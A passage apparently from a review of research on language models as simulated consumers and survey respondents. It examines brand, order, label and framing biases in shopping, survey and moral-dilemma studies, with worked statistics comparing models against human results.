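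Their loyalty cards recorded a smaller change. In the following week, the own brand's share of their purchases rose 15 percentage points from a base of 8%, compared with other people who had shopped in the same stores on the same days. The increase shrank to 8 points in the rest of the first month and to 2 points over the next four months. Even trying the product changed most of these shoppers' habits only briefly.

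The shoppers could taste the drinks when the labels were hidden, but a model with the brand names masked has only the remaining text. A masked simulation should therefore be compared with a human survey that removes the same names, rather than with a taste test, which measures something the prompt doesn't contain.

### Famous and niche brands in simulated surveys

Surveys allow a more direct comparison because people and models can answer the same questions. In *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 461 American soft-drink buyers and had GPT-4o answer as each buyer's "digital twin", based on age, income, education and other demographics. The questions covered four famous brands, such as Coca-Cola and Sprite, and four niche ones, such as Moxie and Dry.

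The twins matched their human counterparts in about 79% of answers about which brands they knew, would consider or bought. They selected famous brands more often than niche ones, as people did, but selected the famous ones too often. Their ratings were too positive for both kinds of brand, especially the famous ones, and differed from the human ratings by an average of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. The twins also varied less than people did. A company using such data could rank the brands correctly and still badly overestimate the number of buyers.

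*LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior* (Morris and Leff, 2025) reports larger errors for coffee. Verasight, which published the study, sells surveys of real people and so benefits if synthetic surveys look unreliable. The paper includes an example prompt, which makes the method easier to judge. GPT-5 answered as each of 1,519 American adults from a human survey, using a persona based on their demographics and political views.

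| Survey answer | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Has heard of Starbucks | 91% | 100% |
| Has heard of Dunkin' | 87% | 100% |
| Bought coffee from Dunkin' in the past year | 47% | 92% |
| Drinks coffee at least once a day | 56% | 91% |
| Never drinks coffee | 17% | 0% |

The simulated percentages were off by an average of 19.8 points. Awareness of Peet's, a smaller coffee chain, was 25.5 points too high, a much larger error than for Starbucks. But awareness of Starbucks could be at most nine points too high, because 91% of people knew it. A model's training data covers all these chains, and a demographic persona provides little basis for predicting who has never heard of one.

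GPT-5 simulated far too many coffee drinkers, which would mean more customers for every chain, so the Dunkin' purchase figure is not purely a brand effect. The prompt may also have contributed to the error. It told the model to think very hard about how each trait should affect the answer, which could encourage stereotypes. Morris and Leff do not report results under another wording.

When the persona also included coffee habits and spending, the average error on a question about Starbucks prices fell from 20 to 9 points.

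### Recommending a product and simulating a buyer

In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 product categories. In 26 categories, the most common answer changed when he asked for a recommendation and then for the brand they would pick, rather than asking them to name a brand. It changed from Nike to Brooks for running shoes and from Starbucks to Peet's for coffee chains. A good adviser might make a similar distinction, recommending Brooks to a runner while knowing that most runners wear Nike.

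Parikh traced the change in three families of open models whose developers released versions from each stage of training. The models' picks moved away from the market leaders mainly during the stage that teaches a model which of two answers is better. A recommendation may therefore reflect what training rewarded as good advice, which is a poor guide to what people buy.

Recommendation rates are also an unreliable substitute for market shares because they may not reflect how popular brands are. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked six models for brands in five categories, including cat food and cordless drills, and many established brands did not appear. A brand's prominence in the answers was related to search interest and online discussion, but there was little sign that it followed conventional measures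 of popularity. Describing the user's needs also changed which brands the models recommended. Chu and Hou described a programmer with oily skin, and describing a different user might have produced different results.

Some of these findings should also apply to simulated buyers. The name alone can change the answer whether the model is giving advice or simulating a buyer, as the Neutrogena test confirms. Incomplete masking is also a risk in both roles, because it depends on what the model can recognise in the text. The size and direction of a brand effect do not carry over, since the models moved away from market leaders when they gave advice but exaggerated purchases of famous brands when they answered surveys. A result from one simulated buyer may not hold for another either. Even the preference for a MacBook in Brand and colleagues' laptop studies changed sign between models.

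A break-even point of 0.075 stars is useful to a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its product, but it is little evidence of how many customers would switch. To find that out, a researcher would need to ask people and simulated buyers the same questions about the same products, under both real and invented names, and compare how much each group's choices change. None of the name substitutions described here included that comparison with people.

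## Similarity ratings and web shops: the order and labels of the options

Even a prompt that names no brands has to put one option first and label each option. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, measured how much these arbitrary decisions affect the answer. Their task did not involve shopping, and neither option was better on average, so any consistent preference had to come from the prompt.

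### Which set is closer?

Each question showed three sets of five items, such as countries, and asked whether the second or the third set was more similar to the first. The researchers drew the items at random from lists in six categories, with 30 triplets of sets per category. They varied five things about the prompt.

| Feature | Two versions |
|---|---|
| Kind of label | Letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *) |
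| Order of the labels | A, B, C or A, C, B (and likewise for the symbols) |
| Order of the sets | One comparison set first, or the other |
| Framing | Which set is "closer", or which is "farther" |
| Justification | Answer only, or answer with an explanation |

Combining these features in every possible way gives 2⁵ = 32 prompts for each triplet, or 5,760 in total. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, run at temperature 0, gave 5,447 usable answers. Brucks and Toubia repeated the experiment with GPT-3 and Llama 3.1. An unbiased respondent would score about 50% in every cell of the next table.

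| Share of answers | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option over second | 53.2% | 63.2% | 58.1% |
| B over C | 64.1% | 74.3% | 76.7% |
| % over * | 77.2% | 54.2% | 76.7% |

The paper's breakdowns of GPT-4's share for B average about 74%. One sentence in the paper gives this share as 63.21%, but that is the figure for the first option.

GPT-4 had a stronger order bias than GPT-3 but a weaker preference between the symbols. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether order or labels would influence its answer, it replied that they would not.

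### Telling an order bias from a label bias

A researcher who always lists B before C can't tell whether the model prefers the first option or the letter B. Swapping the labels separates the two. Let *p* be the share of answers that name the first option when B comes first, and *q* the same share when C comes first. Then

share for the first option = (p + q) / 2

share for B = (p + 1 − q) / 2

When the options were labelled with letters, GPT-4 chose the first option in 53.55% of cases and the option labelled B in 74.27%. Solving for *p* and *q* gives 0.78 and 0.29. The remaining values in the table come from the same calculation for the symbols, where the first-option share was 73.35%. Both calculations ignore the few failed answers.

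| Labels in the order shown | Chose the first option | Chose the second option |
|---|---|---|
| B, then C | 78% | 22% |
| C, then B | 29% | 71% |
| %, then * | 78% | 22% |
| *, then % | 69% | 31% |

With the labels in their usual order, GPT-4 looks equally biased with letters and with symbols. Swapping the labels shows that it mostly followed the letter B when the labels were letters and the first position when they were symbols. The researchers also swapped the sets, so a real difference in similarity could not be mistaken for either bias.

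This matters for choice experiments that require a one-letter answer, as Mohammadi's does. Randomising which product comes first, while always labelling the first one A, balances the order and label biases together but cannot show which of them affects the answers.

### Framing and justification

Asking GPT-4 for an explanation lowered its share of choices for the first option from 67.87% to 58.28%, and for the option labeled B from 78.76% to 69.50%. Asking GPT-3 for an explanation made its order bias worse.

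The framing of the question also affected GPT-4's choices. It chose the first option in 70.36% of cases when asked which set was closer to Set A and in 56.37% when asked which was farther. It chose the option labeled B in 79.68% of cases under the first wording and 68.60% under the second. Brucks and Toubia suggest that the model may treat position and label as part of what it compares, since the first option is nearer to Set A on the page and B is nearer to A in the alphabet.

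That can't be the whole explanation. If the first option only seemed closer, GPT-4 should have picked it less than half the time when asked for the farther set, but it picked it 56% of the time. If GPT-4 tends both to name the first option whatever the question and to judge that option closer, and the two effects add, then the first effect is about 13 percentage points and the second about 7. Their sum matches the 20-point excess over 50% under "closer", and their difference matches the 6-point excess under "farther". The researchers also raise the possibility that "closer" is the more familiar question and that familiar questions get less careful answers.

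GPT-4 was most biased when the sets were labelled A, B and C in that order and the model was asked which was closer, which is how most people would write the prompt by default. It chose B in 91.67% of those cases. For Llama 3.1, the most biased combination used symbols as labels, and the model chose the first option, labelled %, in 99.44% of cases. Symbols reduced GPT-4's label bias, but choosing them for that reason would have worked badly with Llama.

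### Three attempted remedies

Disclosing that a price was random had improved the grocery simulation, so Brucks and Toubia tried disclosing that the order and labels were random. They used single words instead of sets and kept the letters and the "closer" question. A third of the 64,800 prompts ended with "I have randomized the order and labels of these two items." Another third included a statement that the researchers had chosen the order and labels, and the rest included neither statement.

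The statements made almost no difference to GPT-4. Its share for the first option stayed between 63.8% and 65.0%, and its share for B between 66.0% and 67.3%. Its preference for B apparently doesn't come from assumptions that such statements can correct. Both statements made Llama 3.1 favour the second option instead of the first, and more strongly. Because two contradictory statements had the same effect, Llama seems to have reacted more to the mention of order and labels than to what was said about them.

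The second remedy was to replace the letters with symbols, which are less common as labels. This cut GPT-4's label bias from 74% to 54% but raised how often it chose the first option from 54% to 73%. In Llama 3.1, symbols reduced neither label bias nor order bias.

The third remedy, averaging over all 32 prompts, did cancel the biases. GPT-4 chose the arbitrary "Set 2" in 50.01% of cases overall and Llama 3.1 in 50.06%, although the share had been as high as 100% for individual prompts.

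These two percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Brucks and Toubia recommend taking the majority answer for each triplet, but 180 majority answers can't produce a share of 50.01%, so the figure is probably the share of all individual answers. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50% on that measure, because each set came first in half the prompts. The researchers acknowledge that a coin flip would be unbiased too, so they ran another experiment with single words and compared GPT-4's answers with those of Word2Vec, an older method for measuring how related two words are. Averaging made GPT-4's answers more accurate by that rough standard, which is a better reason to average than the two percentages are.

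### What averaging requires

To average over prompt variations, a researcher must list the features that might matter and use every combination equally often. Each feature with two versions doubles the number of prompts, so five features need 32 prompts and ten need 1,024. Brucks and Toubia advise balancing at least order and labels, which takes four prompts for a pair of options. Eight products can be listed in 40,320 orders, but eight rotations of one list put every product in every position once.

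Using many prompts need not cost more if a study already repeats its questions. Brand and colleagues drew 150 answers for each pair of products, and someone with the same budget could take four or five answers from each of 32 prompts.

Averaging over versions suits order and labels because swapping them should not change the answers, and any advantage one option gets from its position or label in one version goes to the other option in the next. Most wording choices lack this symmetry. For example, the two versions of Brand and colleagues' laptop question produced very different purchase rates, and there is no reason to assume that their average is correct.

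Averaging can also understate how strong a preference is. Suppose a model prefers one laptop to another with log-odds of 1, and that a product's log-odds rise by 3 when it is listed first and fall by 3 when it is listed second.

| Position of the preferred laptop | Log-odds | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| No position effect | 1 | 73% |
| First | 4 | 98% |
| Second | −2 | 12% |
| Average of first and second | | 55% |

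The averaged answers favour the better laptop, but a share of 55% corresponds to log-odds of only 0.20. A statistical model that includes position as a variable would recover the full value of 1. Estimates of willingness to pay are less distorted than forecasts of market share, because the attribute and price coefficients shrink by the same or nearly the same proportion.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) studies AI shopping agents, models that choose products on a user's behalf, and expresses the effect of a seller's message as an equivalent change in price. An estimate pooled across balanced orders generally differs from the average of the estimates for each position, so the paper treats the pooled estimate as a summary and not as the effect of the message with position effects removed. When the agents saw the products as images, position decided their choices almost completely, and the paper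 could not estimate the value of an image. Choices made this way are nearly tied across balanced orders, whatever the products are.

### Eight products in a mock shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a web shop in which position is one variable among several. An AI agent sees a page with two rows of four products and buys one. For each trial, the researchers shuffled the products, changed prices, ratings and review counts, and attached tags such as "Sponsored" at random. They ran between 3,700 and 4,000 usable trials with each of three models and fitted a logit model in which

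utility = position + tags + b₁·ln(price) + b₂·ln(reviews) + b₃·rating + the product's own appeal

They assigned positions at random, so better products were no more likely to be in the top row. The next table converts their coefficients into probabilities of choosing a product that the agent would pick 10% of the time if it were in the bottom right corner. The appeal of the other seven products is held fixed.

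| Place in the top row | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22% | 49% | 11% |
| Second | 40% | 24% | 7% |
| Third | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| Fourth | 27% | 24% | 14% |

The best position was different for each model. Gemini even chose the product less often when it was second in the top row than when it was in the bottom right corner. Correcting for position with a rule learned from one model could therefore make the estimates from another worse.

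Because price enters the choice model as a logarithm, the willingness to pay for a better position is a percentage of the price. For Claude, the coefficient is 1.224 for moving from the second row to the first and −1.623 for log price. Since exp(1.224 / 1.623) = 2.13, a seller whose product moved up could raise its price by 113% without losing sales. The equivalent increase was about 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini.

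The agents still showed position bias when Allouah and colleagues gave them a plain text list, so the page layout was not the cause. Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first entry, and Gemini favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position did not reduce the bias much in either format. Adding an instruction to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price but left some position bias.

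### Tags and edited descriptions

The tags had the same direction of effect in all three models but very different sizes. For a product with a 10% chance of selection:

| Tag | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Overall Pick | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

"Overall Pick" is an endorsement by the shop, so it carries information that a sensible buyer might use. A low-stock tag had no detectable effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini slightly less likely to choose the product.

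In a separate experiment, the researchers asked a second model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent. They gave it the page, the product's feature list and every product's market share, and told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The agents then repeated the same 200 shuffled trials with the new text. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini.

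In three quarters of the combinations of model and product category behind these averages, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the other changes were very large, including 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini. Unlike Monaco and colleagues' rewrites, which had almost no effect, the mock-shop edits could add real features that the original description had left out. Some of the gain may therefore come from better information rather than sensitivity to wording.

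### Order bias in newer tests

The three models in these tables date from 2025 or earlier. The latest version of the study reports that agents have improved at simple tasks with one clearly best product but still have strong position biases, which differ between AI companies and between versions of a model. The same team, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, present the study on a poster that also covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. For these models too, position effects vary by model, a sponsored tag makes a product less likely to be chosen, the shop's endorsement makes it more likely, and an edited description can raise sales.

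Other tests from 2026 mostly find smaller effects. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, the agent chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the seller's message was weak. This is consistent with position mainly settling close decisions, as brand names did in Chu and Hou's skincare experiments.

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) used lists of five hotels. Across all models, the second hotel was chosen 2.1 percentage points less often than the first, and the fifth 3.7 points less often. Most models barely reacted to position, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points, a serious order effect that the average alone would not have revealed. The plan was to use token probabilities to separate the effect of position from that of the letters labelling the hotels, but none of the models returned them in usable form. Brucks and Toubia's method of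 crossing order and labels can separate the two effects using only the models' choices.

The amount of reasoning before the answer may explain some of the differences. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, studied AI agents that shop for a user and found that position affected the final choice mainly when reasoning effort was set low. Some models chose products in the middle of the list less often, and more effort reduced this penalty in each of these models. GPT-4's smaller biases when it had to explain itself are consistent with this, though GPT-3's results are not. A study that uses the cheapest setting to save money may therefore have more order bias in its results.

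### Whether people react in the same way

People have order effects too, so an order effect in a simulation is not necessarily an error. Allouah and colleagues did not test people in their shop, but they note that human shoppers also favour products near the top and respond to endorsements, and that the models' price elasticities, from −1.6 to −2.2, resemble published human ones. However, they also point out that the models' reactions differ so much in size that most or all of them must differ from people's. Their agents also shopped for a user, whereas a simulated respondent answers as the shopper.

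Comparisons of models and people have given different results. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Cherep and others in which nudges, design choices that steer a decision without restricting the options, affected AI agents significantly more than people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a weaker position bias in most models than in people who did the same task with randomly ordered options. Nudges include much more than position, so both results may be correct. People may also show a position effect partly because some stop reading before the end of a list, which can't happen to a model that receives the whole list at once.

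In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation on questions from the Pew Research Center. They made five changes known to shift people's survey answers, such as reversing the answer options or replacing "not allowed" with "forbidden", and introduced three kinds of typing error known not to. No model reproduced all five human shifts, and typing errors affected every model's answers.

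Training on human ratings of answers, which turns a raw model into a chat assistant, made the models less sensitive to the changes that affect people's answers and more sensitive to typing errors. Models that matched the distribution of human opinions well were no more likely to react to wording as people do. Simulated surveys are usually tested by how well they match human answers under one wording, but a good match there is little help in predicting what happens under another. To test response order, the researchers reversed the answers but kept the letters in order from A, so their test combines order bias with label bias.

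Tjuatja and colleagues compared models with the direction of effects in older human studies. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five open models the same altered instructions for two tasks, rating how offensive a text was and naming the emotion in it. For each wording, ten Americans judged each text, and each person saw only one wording per task. The researchers measured how far the distribution of answers moved from the distribution under a base wording, with 0 meaning no change.

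| Change to the offensiveness instructions | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| A conjunction added to the list of ratings | 0.31 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Ratings listed in reverse order | 0.32 | 0.18–0.48 |
| A finer or coarser rating scale | 0.35 | 0.35–0.57 |

In the first row, people's answers appear to change more than the models' mostly because ten human answers per text give a much noisier distribution than the 100 that the researchers drew from each model. The human figures hardly vary with the kind of change, but reversing the ratings shifted every model's answers several times as far as adding a conjunction did.

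In significance tests on the human answers, reversing the ratings had a detectable effect on offensiveness judgements, but shuffling the emotion labels did not. Typing errors in the labels had a detectable effect on the emotion answers but not on the offensiveness judgements. Asking people to be careful changed their emotion labels but hardly affected the models. These tests treat the answers to different texts as independent, although each person judged about 20 texts, so some of the weaker effects may not be real.

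Li and colleagues could have measured the noise directly by giving the base wording to a second group of people. If two groups with identical instructions also differed by about 0.3, that difference would be the baseline for every other human figure in the table. Chen and colleagues measured this noise for models by repeating prompts. Without the same control for people, we can't conclude that a simulated respondent is too sensitive to order.

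## Shopping motives and moral dilemmas: framing the same decision differently

The letter that labels an option is unrelated to its content, so a preference for the letter B is easy to recognise as an error. A change in how the prompt describes the decision is harder to judge. Suppose a shopper asks which of two chef's knives to buy. "My old one has worn out" and "I'd like to cook with something better" describe different needs, and a sensible adviser might recommend different knives. Adding "only" before a price, however, gives the adviser no new facts about the knives or their prices.

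The classic example of changing only how a choice is described comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, use a version in which a disease threatens 600 people. A safe programme saves 200 of them for certain, and a risky one has a 1-in-3 chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. In the other wording, 400 people die for certain under the safe programme. The outcomes are identical, but people tend to prefer the safe programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, a pattern called the gain-loss framing effect.

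Someone who switches programmes in the disease problem breaks the rule that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice, because the facts have not changed. An adviser who recommends different knives to the two shoppers does not break this rule, because the shoppers asked different questions. *Framing Matters* (2026) defines framing effects in the same narrow way and argues that research on language models often confuses them with persuasion or with changes in the facts.

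Even in the disease problem, "200 people are saved" leaves the reader to infer that the other 400 die. A model that assumed a different outcome for those 400 would face a different decision, as Gui and Toubia's model may have when it assumed different competitor prices.

### Upgrading a product or replacing it

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested the first kind of frame, which adds a reason for buying. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five versions of each of 100 products, from cheap to expensive, without brand names. They then paired neighbouring versions in both orders, which gave 800 choices between a standard option and a premium one that typically cost a little over twice as much.

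Before the question, the shopper gave either no reason or one of five pairs of cues. "Hedonic" cues suggest buying for enjoyment, and "functional" cues for practical use.

| What the cue varies | Hedonic version | Functional version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curious and considering an upgrade | Replacing a worn-out product without overpaying |
| Shop page | Staff picks with notes on quality | Comparison page sorted by price |
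| Source of the money | Gift card | Ordinary bank account |
| Justification | A treat after a demanding project | An ordinary, practical purchase |
| Focus | How the product would improve the experience | How to complete the purchase and what to compare |

With the neutral condition, this makes 8,800 questions. The researchers repeated them with ten prices for the premium option (88,000 questions) and five variants of its quality (44,000), for a total of about 140,000.

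They needed these repetitions to test a theory of how people choose. In the theory, the value of a product is

value = α_Q × quality − α_P × price

where the two weights depend on how the buyer categorises the purchase. A hedonic purchase should draw attention to quality and away from price. But a cue could also make the premium option more attractive at every price without changing either weight. These invented figures show the difference.

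| Effect of the cue | Premium share at the original price | Premium share at double the price |
|---|---|---|
| Functional cue | 50% | 33% |
| Hedonic cue, general lift only | 73% | 58% |
| Hedonic cue, general lift and half the price sensitivity | 73% | 66% |

The two hedonic rows are identical at the original price, so only the price change shows whether the cue made the buyer less sensitive to price. Sun and colleagues therefore regressed the log-odds of the premium option on the cue, the logarithm of the price or quality ratio, and their product. The coefficient on the product measures how much the cue changes sensitivity to the ratio.

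All 12 models chose the premium option more often with hedonic cues than with functional ones, and the average model did so more than twice as often, which agrees with human studies. The effects on price and quality sensitivity mostly did not agree with those studies. Ten models returned the probabilities needed to measure these effects, which gives 50 combinations of model and cue. The hedonic cue lowered price sensitivity and raised quality sensitivity, as predicted, in 26% of the combinations. Both moved in the opposite direction in 12%, and only one moved as predicted in the other 62%.

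Four of the ten models (GLM 5.2, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 32B) matched the prediction when results were averaged over the five cues, but no model matched it for every cue. The shop-page cue had the predicted effect in six models, and the reason-for-shopping cue had it in none.

Willingness to pay depends on the ratio of the two weights, so this test is stricter than necessary for estimating it. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, the hedonic version of the focus cue lowered both sensitivities. If price sensitivity fell by the larger proportion, willingness to pay for quality would still have risen. Some of the mixed combinations may therefore fit the theory's basic prediction that the ratio rises.

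The shifts in choice also don't show that the model is irrational. The prompt ends with "Which option should I choose?", so the model is advising a shopper, and good advice depends on what the shopper wants. The printed examples of the cues include "without overpaying" and a page "sorted by price", although the paper states that the cues never mention price or quality. Changing the source of the money comes closest to describing the same choice in different words, because the shopper keeps whatever is left over either way, though money on a gift card is less useful than money in the bank. This change had the smallest effect, raising premium choices by 36%, compared with 248% for the justification cue.

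Cues from earlier questions carried over to later ones. Seven open models chose the premium option in 49% of neutral questions after eight example questions with functional cues about other products, and in 74% after eight with hedonic cues. A study that asks its questions in a single conversation could produce this effect by accident.

Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to the cues. The researchers tested four Qwen 3 models with and without reasoning. Reasoning did not reduce the cues' effect on choices in any of the four, and it increased the effect in two. No people answered these questions, so the comparison with humans relies on the theory and on older studies that used other materials.

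### Answering "no" to both questions

Moral dilemmas make it easier to hold the facts constant while changing the question. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The question is either whether you leave the call to help or whether you stay on it rather than help. Language models often answer "no" to both, which is contradictory.

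In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 to advise people or to answer as a person would. Their first study compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. The models were more altruistic than people. In the moral dilemmas, they also had a stronger omission bias, meaning a preference for doing nothing over acting.

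A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" now meant the decision that "no" had meant before, and vice versa. Most models leaned towards "no" under both wordings, so their decision flipped, while people's decisions stayed fairly stable. The results held in a third study, which used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. The preprint *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024) gives a sample of 491 people for this third study.

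To find out where the biases arise, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot showed both biases, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Fine-tuning in general is therefore not the cause. But the comparison covers only one model family and does not identify which part of the chatbot training is responsible.

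When a dilemma is about whether to act, answering "no" also means doing nothing, so a bias toward "no" is easy to confuse with omission bias, the preference for doing nothing. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measured omission bias with 218 pairs of scenarios in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend could end its suffering. In the first version, you decide whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and you decide whether to stop him. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die quickly in the second.

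Across eight models, the share of such double refusals ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Random answers would give 25%. The larger model had the lower share in each of three model families. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also answered "yes" to both questions in 23% of pairs, so its low share partly reflects a bias towards acting. Because "no" means inaction in both versions, a model biased towards the word itself would have the same share as one biased towards inaction.

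The average also depends on which dilemmas are in the test. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios where a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The eight models gave double refusals in about 30% of these scenarios and about 12% of the excluded ones.

### Separating the word from the verdict

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the effects that these designs combine. He asked ten newer models about 20 dilemmas, wording the questions with both "approve" and "oppose" and listing either "yes" or "no" first. He then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The full study used 1.35 million trials.

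Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed a course of action 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it required answering "yes" than when it required answering "no". In this test, "yes" was printed first and reasoning was off. The word accounted for 70 of those points and its position for the other 21. With neutral labels, the model had almost no preference for agreeing or disagreeing.

GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, showed the opposite pattern. When it answered with letters, it endorsed a course of action 42 points more often if endorsing meant agreeing with the question. When it answered "yes" or "no", the difference was only 8 points, small enough to be chance. A researcher who only swapped "approve" and "oppose" in a yes-or-no question would have judged Luna nearly unbiased.

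Reasoning reduced the total yes-or-no difference for Sonnet 4.5 by 70 points. At the highest reasoning setting tested, Luna's preference for agreeing fell to 22 points.

Huang's remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify it. In 97.5% of cases the answer gave a single course of action, and judge models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the classifications. This removes the influence of the answer labels, but the wording of the question can still affect the answer. In Brand and colleagues' laptop study, which accepted free text, purchase rates still depended on how the question was worded.

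### From "Case 1" to "(A)"

A label bias can look like a moral preference if the experiment is unbalanced. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an earlier study in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The earlier study was effectively a conjoint study, with attributes such as age, sex and number of people.

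In the earlier study's data, choosing "Case 1" meant sparing the larger group about three quarters of the time. It also usually meant sparing the old rather than the young, and pets rather than humans. A model that favoured "Case 1" regardless of its content would therefore appear to have all these preferences. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B almost always picked "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

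They then balanced the scenarios and repeated the test with four open models. Changing the labels alters this share of valid answers:

| Model | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% |

Some of these changes may be random, because the researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6 and don't report running the same prompt more than once. Adding a double bar between parts of the prompt changed 11% of the largest model's answers, so chance probably explains no more than about half of these changes, which affected 20% of its answers.

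Only 13% of that model's decisions were the same under all 16 prompts. Its answers were much more stable when the scenarios differed in a single attribute that influenced its choices. On average, changing the prompt produced a conflicting answer in 16% of choices between humans and pets but in 70% of choices between men and women. Huang and Sun and colleagues also found the largest framing effects where the model was close to indifferent. Conjoint studies need such close choices to estimate trade-offs precisely, so their results are especially likely to be affected by framing.

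### Swapping the payoffs of "cooperate" and "defect"

In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each choose whether to cooperate with the other or defect. If both cooperate, each serves one year, and if both defect, each serves three. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five.

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, swapped the payoffs of the two moves but kept their names, so that both players did better if both "defected". The table shows, for three phrasings of this version, how often GPT-4o's first move was the one that is better for both players when both choose it. Each figure comes from 20 runs.

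| Phrasing | Usual payoffs, no reasoning | Swapped payoffs, no reasoning | Usual payoffs, reasoning | Swapped payoffs, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Omits the name, keeps "cooperate" and "defect" | 100% | 70% | 100% | 35% |
| Calls the moves X and Y | 75% | 70% | 95% | 100% |

When the prompt named the game, GPT-4o always chose "cooperate", whatever the payoffs. Under the swapped payoffs, that choice could be selfish, because "cooperate" then gives the shorter prison sentence in that round whatever the other prisoner does. But a player who followed the payoffs would not switch from a generous choice to a selfish one just because the options' names were swapped.

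Ong suggests that reasoning may strengthen a model's assumptions about a familiar game. The second row supports this, but the third is evidence against it. The neutral version also replaced years in prison with lost dollars and called the game a competition, so the new names may not explain all of the improvement. He recommends neutral wording, which makes sense for testing whether a model reads the rules. But in a simulation of people who saw the words "cooperate" and "defect", neutral wording would remove something that may have influenced them too.

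### Lives saved and lives lost

The gain-loss effect has been studied in people the longest, and many language models show it strongly. Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models four scenarios like the disease problem, each in a gain and a loss version. All six answered without a separate reasoning step. In some conditions, the models could first read up to four of seven cards on topics such as the options' costs, timing and worst cases. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under the gain wording.

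| Model | No cards | Two cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

More information seems to weaken the framing effect in most models, but most of the cards contained arguments for the safe option. The models already chose that option at least 83% of the time under the gain wording, so anything that made it more attractive would narrow the gap between the wordings. Testing cards that favoured the gamble would show whether information itself reduces the effect.

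The researchers also surveyed 198 students. When students read at most one card before deciding, their decisions showed a gap of 19 points, smaller than any model's gap without cards. But the students' gain and loss scenarios were about different subjects, and the gain scenarios always came first, so the students' gap isn't directly comparable with the models' gaps.

Other tests found weaker or less human-like effects. Bose found the effect in gpt-oss-120B only when he named the experiment. It then grew when he replaced the disease outbreak with an invented logistics failure, so the model was not simply repeating textbook answers to a familiar text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a decision model called Jev picked the safe option almost every time under both wordings, but its reported probabilities shifted strongly. In an edited scenario, the loss wording made it rate the gamble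 as less likely to be right, the reverse of the human pattern.

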